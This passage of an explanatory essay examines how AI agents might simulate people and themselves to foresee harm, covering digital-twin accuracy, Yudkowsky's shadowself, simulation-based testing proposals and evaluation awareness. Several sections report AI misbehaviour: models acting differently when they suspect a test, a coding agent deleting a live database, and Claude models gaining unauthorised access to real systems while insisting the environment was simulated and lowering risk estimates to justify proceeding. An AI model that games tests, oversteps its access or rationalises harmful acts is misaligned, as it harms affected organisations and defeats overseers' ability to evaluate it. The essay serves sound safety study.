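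Consciousness may also depend on more than computation. Bostrom and Shulman assume that the right computation produces experience on any hardware. The philosopher John Searle objected to this kind of view in 1980, arguing that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, and its supporters conclude that an ordinary computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Bostrom and Shulman reject both positions, but no experiment has settled which view is right.

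According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), it is reasonable to assign at least a 50% chance that an emulation of a whole human brain is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that those interests are at least comparable to an ordinary human's. Even at 1%, an agent could run no more than 100 rollouts before the simulation's expected harm equaled the harm it prevented. Today's predictive models are nothing like brain emulations, so the probability for them should be much lower. According to *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, even people who work on AI welfare tend to doubt that existing systems have moral status, though methods of testing for it are at an early stage.

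Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post doubted that personhood is all or nothing. One cared less about a dog than about a human, and less still about a fly. Another asked which atom's removal would make someone stop being a person. A one-sided test can still work if personhood comes in degrees, because its threshold can be set well before the doubtful cases. But small amounts of moral worth can add up. If each of the 50 million people simulated in a day mattered a thousandth as much as a real person, together they would matter as much as 50,000 people.

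Recent papers also disagree about what a test should look for. *From cacophony to hierarchy* allows that a conscious system might have no moral claims if none of its experiences felt good or bad. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the debate about sentience has hidden a more direct route to moral status. If so, a system that a test found not to be conscious might still deserve protection. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also discusses David Chalmers's question of how many subjects a single AI system supports. A program that predicts how a crowd will behave might contain a thousand subjects, one, or none.

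### How well language models predict people

The usual cheap way to simulate someone is now a *digital twin*, a language model given information about a particular person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built such agents for 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The agents matched the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would match 68%.

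*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives later figures on the same scale. Agents given both interview and survey data scored 0.86, but agents given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. On economic games, where people make choices instead of stating opinions, the score was 0.66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a larger test with new questions. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which over 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions each. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and gave the same questions to their digital twins. In all, 1,784 people took part.

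| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so an error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 0.833. By this measure, adding hundreds of a person's answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variance in people's answers, and using it to predict someone's answer reduces the typical error by only 2%.

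These figures are for GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any setting was 0.232. Park's team had reported much higher correlations, but they compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with.

Some of the twins' errors are especially bad for predicting accidents. Their answers tended to reflect knowledge that the real people lacked and to favor the more rational option, so an agent that relied on the twins would underestimate how often people misread a label or press the wrong button. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, so the agent's mistakes could put these people at greater risk.

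Averages are easier to predict than individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people with their digital twins in 12 experiments from the same dataset. In one, changing the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The averages were also unreliable. In an experiment on sunk costs, the twins' answers shifted in the opposite direction to people's.

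Wang and colleagues also tried a more favourable case, in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how the other party saw them. A person's party is obviously relevant here, and the best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. Participants in the original study overestimated the other side's hostility by 24 to 38 points. When GPT-5.4 estimated these average gaps for a second group, its estimates differed from the original results by an average of 26.5 points. Correcting them with answers from 500 real people reduced the difference to 3.7 points, but such a correction can't supply missing information about individuals.

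A low average error can therefore be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same when models estimated people's personalities from their writing. Many of the models gave estimates close to what is typical of the population, which keeps the error small for most people but gives little information about any of them.

### People who react to the prediction

All these tests compare predictions with the behavior of people who never saw them. An agent's predictions can change what people do, either because the agent announces them or because it acts on them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. A model trained on old records describes how people behaved before they could react to the agent.

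Retraining the model does not always help. In the earlier traffic example, when the agent announces that a share *x* of drivers will take a bridge, a share 0.9 − 0.5*x* does. If it announces 20%, 80% take the bridge. If it learns from this and announces 80%, 50% do, and if it then announces 50%, 65% do. Each error is half the one before, so the forecasts approach 60%, which is correct. If drivers react more strongly, so that the share is 1.32 − 1.2*x*, a forecast of 60% would still be correct, but each error is 1.2 times the one before, so retraining moves the forecasts further from 60%.

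A correct forecast can also be harmful. Suppose drivers have the weaker reaction, and the bridge is safe only if at most half of them use it. Announcing 60% would be accurate but would overload the bridge, while falsely announcing 80% would bring the share down to 50%. An honest agent would do better to tell drivers about the limit, though it would then need to predict how they react to that.

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if an AI announced it. If a trusted AI announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails, but if the AI announces that the bank is sound, it survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the AI's choice between them decides what happens. *Computation Hazards* calls this a type of control over the user. One remedy it discusses is to ask the AI what it would have predicted if nobody had asked. However, people may act on that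 answer too and make it wrong.

People also adapt to an agent's actions even when it announces nothing. A firm's records may show that staff read every request carefully before approving it. Once an agent sends them hundreds of requests a day, they may start approving them unread. A fixed model of the staff would keep predicting careful checks, so the agent would rely on a safeguard that no longer existed. To foresee the change, the agent would need a more detailed model that simulates how people respond to its behaviour over weeks.

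### Whether useful accuracy comes before risky detail

For many decisions, an agent needs only a count or an average. For example, it can learn from records how many people pass under a window at noon, without simulating anyone's mind. When it needs to know how people in general will respond, a language model corrected with real people's answers can already be useful.

Current models are much worse at predicting individuals, which is some evidence that they don't contain copies of those people. Peng and colleagues found that a digital twin answered more like the same language model with no personal information than like the person it was meant to imitate. A model could still be a person without resembling its subject, but this result gives no support to the idea that today's twins are detailed simulations of people.

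Accuracy has improved so far without simulating minds in more detail. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) raised a small model's accuracy on a set of pricing questions from about 57% to 62% by replacing each person's full survey with a better summary. Peng and colleagues likewise found that a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full answers. People's own inconsistency also limits what more detail could achieve. In the original tests of Twin-2K-500, twins got about 72% of answers right, but the people themselves repeated only about 82% of theirs, so even a perfect copy of someone from a few weeks earlier would probably get many answers wrong.

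When a decision depends on one person, the agent can often ask that person. Asking the engineer whether he would accept the contract takes less computation than simulating him, is probably more accurate, and harms nobody. For most ordinary decisions, then, a simulation probably becomes accurate enough to be useful well before it becomes detailed enough to be morally risky.

The hard cases are situations that few people have been in and nobody can safely stage, such as a crowd caught in a new kind of emergency. Few records exist, and people are poor judges of what they would do in a panic. A detailed simulation would be most useful here, but the simulated people would panic too. Without a working nonperson predicate, an agent that must not harm anyone should not run the simulation and should choose a plan that is safe however the crowd behaves.

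## Simulating the AI's own behaviour

To foresee harm, an agent also has to predict its own behaviour. It will carry out its plans with whatever false beliefs, faulty hardware or distorted goals it has at the time, and any of these can make a harmless plan dangerous. The agent can look for such faults by imagining itself with them. Its developers can also place it in a simulated world and watch how it behaves, but this helps only if it would behave the same way in the real world.

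### Wisdom tournaments

In Yudkowsky's wisdom tournaments, an AI would learn from mistakes it has not made. People are biased in their own favour and defer too readily to authority, and he suggested that science and much of moral philosophy developed to correct these faults. An AI built without these faults might never learn the corrections. It could then fail at the first problem its designers had not prepared it for, even if it handled all the others.

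In a tournament, the AI does roughly the following:

1. Take a problem that it has already solved.
2. Imagine facing the problem with a handicap, such as missing knowledge, false information, bad moral advice, unreliable hardware or an urge to kill.
3. Work out what it would have done in that condition.
4. If it would have failed, look for a general rule or habit that would have saved it, and adopt that.

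By Yudkowsky's standard, the rule in step 4 may assume no more advance knowledge of the right answer than a human programmer had when solving the same problem. For example, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database after guessing that the deletion would affect only the test copy. A rule stating that this volume also held live data would have prevented the loss, but an agent with the false belief couldn't have known that. A rule to find out what a deletion will destroy before ordering it requires no such knowledge, and it protects other databases too.

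An AI may be better at this exercise than people, because it can block its memory of a solution and solve the same problem repeatedly. Yudkowsky hoped that a mind trained to withstand artificial errors would also withstand natural ones, but he posed this as a question and offered no evidence. The agent that dodged fireballs gives the idea a little support, since it did better in the real game after practising in a dream with added randomness, though noise in a video game is very different from a corrupted goal.

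### The shadowself

The obvious way to carry out step 3 is to run a copy of the AI with the faults added. Yudkowsky thought this far too dangerous when the fault is in the goals. Although a simulated refrigerator can't crush anyone, a simulated AI that plans an escape has made a real plan, which it can use if the simulation has a way out. Running the copy inside restricted software adds only one small barrier.

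Yudkowsky's tentative solution was a "shadowself", which the AI imagines instead of running separately. The shadowself's thoughts sit alongside the AI's own under a different label. The AI can see all of them, but the shadowself can see none of the AI's. If the shadowself forms a goal such as breaking out or influencing the real AI, the AI can notice and halt it. Yudkowsky added that imagining only part of the altered mind would be safer, and may be all an AI can do, since no predictor has room for a complete copy of itself. He would leave tournaments with altered goals to mature AIs that understand themselves in detail. A young AI could still practise with weaker reasoning, because its goals would stay intact.

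Yudkowsky also wanted two layers of safeguards, the first able to handle problems twice as bad as expected and the second able to handle problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever fails, the AI should give up tournaments, perhaps permanently. Suppose the second layer fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases where the first does. If the AI stops after the first failure, the total risk of an escape is at most 0.1%, however many tournaments it holds. If it carries on, it runs that risk again at every failure, and the chance of an escape reaches about 50% after 700 failures.

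The calculation assumes that the two layers don't share a fault. But if both rely on the AI's own judgement of which thoughts are dangerous, an AI whose goals have already gone wrong may not object to anything in its shadowself. So someone else has to test it too.

### Two proposals for outside testing

Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), proposed that designers try out an AI in a simulated world before they build it. First, a learning program that cannot act forms a model of the real world by watching people interact with simpler AIs, which Hibbard assumes to be safe. It chooses the model *q* that maximises

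P(record | *q*) × 4^(−length of *q* in bits),

so a model that is ten bits longer than a rival has to make the record about a million times more probable. The designers then run the proposed AI inside this model many times. Afterwards, they explore the results on a map that they can move through in space and time, and they calculate statistics such as people's health and wealth.

These futures show what the AI expects to bring about, so the designers can see whether its goals lead to outcomes they don't want. Hibbard does not claim that the futures are accurate. The same model supplies both the AI's beliefs and the world it acts in, so its plans work out in the simulation as it predicted, and the method can't expose bad predictions.

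The tested AI may know that it is in a simulation, so Hibbard relies on giving it no reason to care about anything outside. Its goals cover only the simulated world up to a fixed end date, and nobody looks at the results until the run is over. Without these restrictions, the AI might offer to help its users in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. Hibbard did not consider the problem fully solved, and thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to let the system act in the real world on their behalf.

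In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz propose testing an AI system while it is in use. They argue that an emergency stop helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. Their "ethical core" is a separate program that runs underneath the AI's software. From time to time it copies the AI and feeds the copy simulated inputs, which at first match what the original is sensing. The copy then faces an invented situation with a known right response, while the original keeps working. If the copy responds wrongly, the core shuts both down. In one example, a rescue robot that has to report as many wounded people as possible learns to wound healthy ones. The core would probably discover this in simulation before the robot hurt anyone.

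This works only if the copy doesn't detect that it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz point to Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests from the tester's use of the accelerator and then adjusted the engine to emit less. Suppose a system would do harm in 1% of real situations, but detects 19 out of 20 tests and behaves well in those. It would have a 61% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it detected none of them, its chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

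Arnold and Scheutz also assume that the scenarios resemble the situations the system will really meet, and that inventing a moral problem together with its solution is much easier than solving one, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from the product. They think this makes a pass very difficult to fake, even for a highly intelligent system. That doesn't follow, because an ill-meaning system can pass by solving the same problems as a well-meaning system of equal ability. They accept that passing guarantees nothing, and would prefer systems with explicit principles that designers can verify in advance.

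### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to relying on any test of this kind. They write that developers have to align an AI, meaning give it the goals they intend, before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment has to hold once it is. Developers can safely test only the first situation. If someone tested a colleague as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country, he might behave well in the town only because the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out.

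Developers could make a weak AI believe that it had a chance to seize power. However, an AI that can be fooled by fake weapons may behave differently from a later one that understands real weapons in detail. To predict the later AI's behaviour from the weak one's, the developers would need a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable. The first real test of that theory would come when a failure could kill everyone.

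Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Newtonian mechanics, which was very accurate for the slow-moving objects people measured. At 17 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Voyager 1 space probe, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by less than 2 parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times what the formula gives. One of the few early warnings was a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who will give Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery and destroy it if it fails. A regulator who refused permission because of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit would have been right, even though nearly all the evidence favoured Newton.

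The objection is strongest for an AI that behaves well only because it can't yet get away with behaving badly. It is much weaker against tests for ordinary carelessness. An agent that deletes databases without checking will probably do so whether or not it has the power to overthrow a government, and a simulated database is enough to test for that habit.

### Retries in a sealed world

Supporters of simulated worlds reply that developers could give themselves as many first attempts as they need. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, an online post, proposes raising the AI in a "simbox", a virtual world that contains no information about ours. The AI could become more powerful than all the characters who give it orders. If it then killed them, the developers would stop the simulation, change the design and start again, much as the rocket company SpaceX reached orbit after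 three failed launches. This partly answers the example of the mock dictator, because the AI would have real power over the only world it knew.

The AI must not suspect that anyone outside is judging it, so the simbox can contain no computers and no mention of AI. It also excludes our religions, because an AI that behaved well to please a god might stop if it lost its faith. The post includes a substitute scripture by an indifferent creator who checks on the world about once every 500 years. Today's language models can't meet these conditions, because they learn from text full of computers, experiments and stories about AI. Developers would have to produce a library for the simbox and train a new AI on it.

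According to the post, obedience has little to do with the physics or appearance of a world, so an AI that obeyed in a million out of a million varied tests would probably obey outside too. A million successes would show that failures were very rare, but only in situations like those tested. On release, the AI would discover that its world was fake and that its makers had deleted earlier AIs that disobeyed. The post suggests preparing for this by having characters lie to the AI, insult it and destroy other AIs in front of it. It also admits that the AI might still want revenge, and that the project could involve mind crime. Developers have less to get right the first time if they can retry the tests, but they can't retry the release.

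Some AI researchers have suggested releasing an AI into one larger simulation after another, so that it stays cautious because it is never sure it has reached the real world. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence could tell when it had. The real world contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The AI could also make a clever trade on the stock market and study the billion human trades that followed, which its operators would find almost impossible to fake.

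### Models that suspect a test

Current models are far from superintelligent, but they often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

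A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's own measure is based on signs inside the model that awareness of a test influenced a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a rate of 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises the company for saying little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

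Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers compared six models' responses to warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real use. The models voiced suspicion in 57 to 84% of test cases and 5 to 24% of real ones, yet they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. One reason may be that they misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

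OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. But a simulated setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can detect even a replay of a real conversation when the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Arnold and Scheutz's requirement that the system never notice a test is therefore getting harder to meet.

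### Mistaking the world for a simulation

The reverse mistake is more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

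In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the outputs the model had received, one at a time, to separate copies of it, which rated 79% of them as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the outputs as real in only about 1% of its actions. It tended to treat realistic details as signs of a very elaborate simulation.

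Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added signs that the situation was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped the original plan.

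An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it took the models' statements about a simulation at face value. It now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence.

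It is hard to establish whether newer models are safer, because the safe way to test them is in another simulation. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, and in one test Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. In a replica of the Mythos 5 case, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

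An agent that is careful only when it believes an act is real will be careless whenever it wrongly believes the act is simulated. Suppose an act gains 10 either way but does harm worth 10,000 if it is real. The agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the act is simulated. In a replay, a questioner asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% or less. With the invented stakes above, the act has an expected value of −490 at 5% and −90 at 1%, so neither estimate would justify it. But even a strict threshold can't restrain an agent that keeps lowering its estimate until the act seems acceptable.

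A safer rule is to avoid harmful acts whether or not their consequences seem real. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Testers could trust their results more if an agent followed this rule consistently, because its behaviour would not change when it suspected a test.

However, an agent that simulates before acting has to be free to try harmful plans inside its own simulator, or it can't learn what they would do. It therefore needs a way to keep those plans separate from real acts without relying on its own reading of the evidence. Yudkowsky's shadowself does this by labelling every imagined thought. The models in the incidents had only a written assurance, which was false. A label would be just as misleading if someone connected the simulator to the world by mistake. An agent that finds signs of such a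 connection should stop and report them, since it loses only a little time if it is still in a simulation.

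## Checking a simulator against the real world

An agent that relies on a simulator needs evidence from outside the simulator that it is right. Engineers, who have long faced the same problem, compare a simulator's predictions with past events and safe trials, then rely on it where they can't run a trial. How much they can trust it there depends on how closely the new case resembles the ones they tested.

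### Verification and validation

Engineers usually check a simulator in two ways. *Verification* tests whether the program solves its equations accurately, and *validation* tests whether those equations describe the real process well enough for the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives similar definitions.

For example, a refrigerator falls 8.29 metres in its first 1.3 seconds if nothing slows it down. A simple program that calculates the fall in steps of 0.1 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, gives 7.65 metres. Halving the steps gives 7.97 metres, and halving them again gives 8.13. The error halves each time, as expected for this method, which is good evidence that the program solves its equation correctly. In most real simulations nobody knows the exact answer, so programmers check whether the results change less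 and less as the steps get shorter.

Using shorter time steps can't reveal that the equation leaves out air resistance. The omission hardly matters for a falling refrigerator, but the same program would be badly wrong about the refrigerator's empty cardboard box. To find this kind of error, someone has to compare the program's output with real falls.

Validation matters even more for a learned world model because it has no written equations of motion to verify. In their survey of safety research, Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid. The validity of a learned simulator depends instead on its data and how well it generalises from them.

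The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects to treating verification and validation as separate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can solve them, and sometimes because the equations' errors offset errors in the calculation. The simulator can then predict well even though its equations are wrong and it solves them inaccurately. Improving only the calculation might then make the predictions worse.

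### What agreement with the data shows

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can establish that a model of a natural system is true. Their main reason is that natural systems are *open*, meaning things outside the model can affect the result. In their example, someone promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but they go out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. A groundwater model is similarly incomplete because nobody can measure the rock everywhere, and samples are usually much smaller than the blocks of ground in the model.

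Agreement with observations doesn't solve this, because different models can produce the same output, as with the two plants that had identical logs. Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a tank gains 7 litres of water an hour because 10 flow in and 3 leak out. A model with an inflow of 12 and a leak of 5 matches every reading of the water level. If an agent shuts off the inflow, the tank loses 3 litres an hour, but the model predicts a loss of 5.

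Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer the word "confirmation", which comes in degrees. Each successful prediction makes a model more probable, especially if the tests are varied, but no number of them proves it. They also criticise a common way of checking groundwater models, in which hydrologists fit a model to half of the data and test it on the other half. The test usually went badly and the hydrologists adjusted the model again, so they ended up tuning it to both halves.

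Other hydrologists went back years later to see how models that had passed such checks had performed. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five of these studies, in which none of the models had made accurate predictions. Some misrepresented the system, and others failed because conditions changed in ways the modellers had not expected. Several were based on records too short to show how much conditions could vary.

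Five groundwater studies are a small sample, but they are more useful to an agent than the argument from logic. That argument applies to every general claim about nature, including the claim that dropped objects fall, so it can't help an agent tell a good model from a bad one. The failed predictions suggest asking how varied the tests were, whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the results, and whether conditions could change.

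### Is an experiment better than a simulation?

An experimenter also has to infer something about the wider world from a limited sample, so it isn't obvious that experiments deserve more trust than simulations. In 2009, Wendy Parker rejected one traditional argument for trusting them more, that an experiment uses the same material as the thing it is about while a computer only represents it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker held that the system under study has to resemble its target in the relevant respects, and that a simulation can do this too. A simulation of the solar system based on our best theory represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could.

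Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, defends experiment while agreeing that sharing a material is not what matters. Roush compares an experimenter and a programmer who have the same question about the actual world, the same background knowledge and equal skill. If the answer depends partly on something neither knows, the experimenter is better placed to find it.

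Roush's main example is the set of experiments that led to the discovery of the atomic nucleus. Around 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil. Nobody knew how the positive charge in an atom was distributed, but the gold scattered the particles anyway. To simulate the experiment, a programmer would have had to guess a distribution, and the result would have followed from that guess.

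The sample must also be the same kind of thing as the target, meaning that the two share the unknown property. All gold atoms share their properties, and so do all tyres of one model, because the factory makes them alike. A buyer can therefore rely on a road test of a few tyres. Sharing a material is not enough, since a ball and a tyre can both be rubber.

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have gone wrong here too. Suppose it had first tried the deletion on a volume that held only test data. That would have been a real experiment on real software, and it would have gone well, but it would not have shown what happens when the volume also holds live data.

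Parker's argument works against anyone who trusts a trial simply because it involves the real material. Roush's argument holds when something unknown affects the outcome and a representative sample is available. If nothing relevant is unknown, Roush accepts that a simulation can be just as good, though people can still use an experiment to check whether they know as much as they think. Parke is more sceptical than Roush, arguing that neither method is better in general and that any advantage depends on the context. In practice, Roush's and Parke's positions are fairly close, because Roush's conditions are facts about the context.

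Particle physicists have extensive experience with simulations that stand in for experiments. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) draws on their practice at the Large Hadron Collider to derive seven requirements that a simulation must meet before it can replace an experiment. Even a simulation that meets all seven may not be good enough, and the paper rejects the claim that simulation and measurement have equal standing.

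Roush's comparison also assumes that both methods are possible. An agent that must avoid harm often can't use the better one, a real-world experiment, for the same reason that doctors can't deliberately infect people to answer a research question. Such an agent has to combine simulation with whatever trials are acceptable.

### Between the tests and beyond them

Combining a simulator with real-world tests works best when the tests fall on both sides of the case in question. Suppose engineers measure a car's braking distance at 10 and 20 metres per second, and their simulator assumes that the distance rises linearly with speed, when it actually rises with the square of the speed. The table assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7 and leaves out the driver's reaction time.

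| Speed | Real braking distance | Simulated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (tested) | 7.3 m | 7.3 m | None |
| 15 m/s | 16.4 m | 18.2 m | 1.8 m too long |
| 20 m/s (tested) | 29.1 m | 29.1 m | None |
| 30 m/s | 65.5 m | 51.0 m | About 15 m too short |
| 40 m/s | 116.5 m | 72.8 m | About 44 m too short |

There is a general rule behind these figures. Let *h* be the gap between two tests and *M* the fastest rate at which the slope of the real curve changes. Between the tests, the error of a straight line is at most

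*Mh*²/8.

At a distance *x* beyond the last test, it can be as large as

*Mx*(*x* + *h*)/2.

Halving the gap between the tests cuts the first limit to a quarter. The second limit never falls below *Mx*²/2, no matter how many tests the engineers add inside the range.

A good theory can extend a simulator's reach beyond the tested conditions. Engineers who know that braking distance rises with the square of the speed could predict the distance at 40 metres per second from a single test at 10. The prediction would fail if something else interfered, such as overheating brakes. Predicting between two tests assumes that the real curve is smooth, so a simulator can be badly wrong there too if the process changes abruptly at some threshold.

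Staying inside the tested range is also hard when many conditions vary at once. Suppose 50 independent conditions affect an outcome, and the tests cover the middle 95% of each one's values. A new situation then has a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of falling inside the tested range for all 50. Most new situations therefore fall outside it for at least one condition, and the engineers have to judge which conditions matter.

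### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The United States has relied on simulation for its nuclear weapons for over three decades. It carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the last on 23 September 1992, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. President Bill Clinton set the policy that followed in 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* explains that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, now combines computation with subcritical experiments, which use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

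Weapons scientists adjust their simulations until they reproduce the explosions recorded in the old tests, then use them to work out how an aged part or a replacement would change the result. The laboratories divide the safety margin by the uncertainty in the prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage of a warhead must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and that the simulation predicts 8, give or take 2. The ratio is (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5. If ageing reduced the prediction to 6.5 with the same uncertainty, the ratio would be 0.75, and the laboratories could no longer be confident that the weapon would work. The method depends on a realistic estimate of the uncertainty, and the estimate may be too small if the simulation leaves something out.

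As the weapons age, they gradually become less like the ones that were tested. To see the effects of ageing early, scientists added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to some samples, so that decades of radiation damage built up within a few years. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last at least a century. In 2019 it criticised the government for giving too little priority to further research on plutonium ageing.

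Officials judge the method a success. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Senate that the heads of the weapons laboratories and the military commander responsible had again certified the stockpile as reliable. The head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, put the number of non-explosive tests at more than a thousand a year, according to TASS. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that the officer nominated to command the nuclear forces also supported the latest certification. A former NNSA official writes in Just Security that the country is confident enough that it is developing a new warhead, the W93, without explosive tests. The NNSA has said that the W93's nuclear components will be based on designs it has already tested, which keeps the warhead close to the existing test data.

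Most of these experts run the programme or used to, and some outside experts want explosive tests of the ageing weapons. Nobody has tested a certified warhead by exploding it since 1992. The experts' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a record of successful predictions would be.

Researchers could make one such comparison in a related field, at the National Ignition Facility in California. The United States built it partly to support the stockpile programme, and it uses lasers to compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Simulations had predicted that the fuel would ignite during a campaign that ended in 2012, but it didn't. Ignition came in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and redesign, when a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. The simulations used some of the same physics as weapons codes, but they had to predict well beyond the tested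 range because earlier lasers had compressed similar capsules with far less energy. Their failure is little evidence about simulations of warheads that closely resemble tested ones, but it is a reason to be wary of simulations of a radically new design.

The policy's future is now uncertain, mostly for political reasons. In late October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later Wright said that the planned tests were "noncritical explosions" of a weapon's other parts, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In March 2026 a senior State Department official testified that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, but the official did not rule out underground nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.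 In May, Wright saw no technical need for an explosive test but said that the president might have "other reasons" for one. On 30 September NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

A nuclear test would have drawbacks beyond the explosion itself. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports the view that other countries would respond with their own tests and catch up on knowledge the United States already has. Testing would also be slow. Exchange Monitor estimates that a full underground test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare and carry out, and a simple one six to ten months. Simulation can therefore be the better choice even if it isn't as good as a test, as long as the weapons stay close to those already tested.

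### Robots that learn in simulation

Robot researchers can check a simulator much more easily, by running the robot. They often find a *sim-to-real gap*, where something that worked in the simulator works less well in the real world. Motors respond late, floors are more slippery than expected, and cameras pick up glare that the simulator leaves out.

*Domain randomisation* reduces the gap by varying the simulator during training. For example, researchers train a robot on simulated floors with many different friction values instead of trying to find the real floor's exact friction. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the name in 2017, when they trained a network on simulated images with random colours, textures and lighting. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real photographs.

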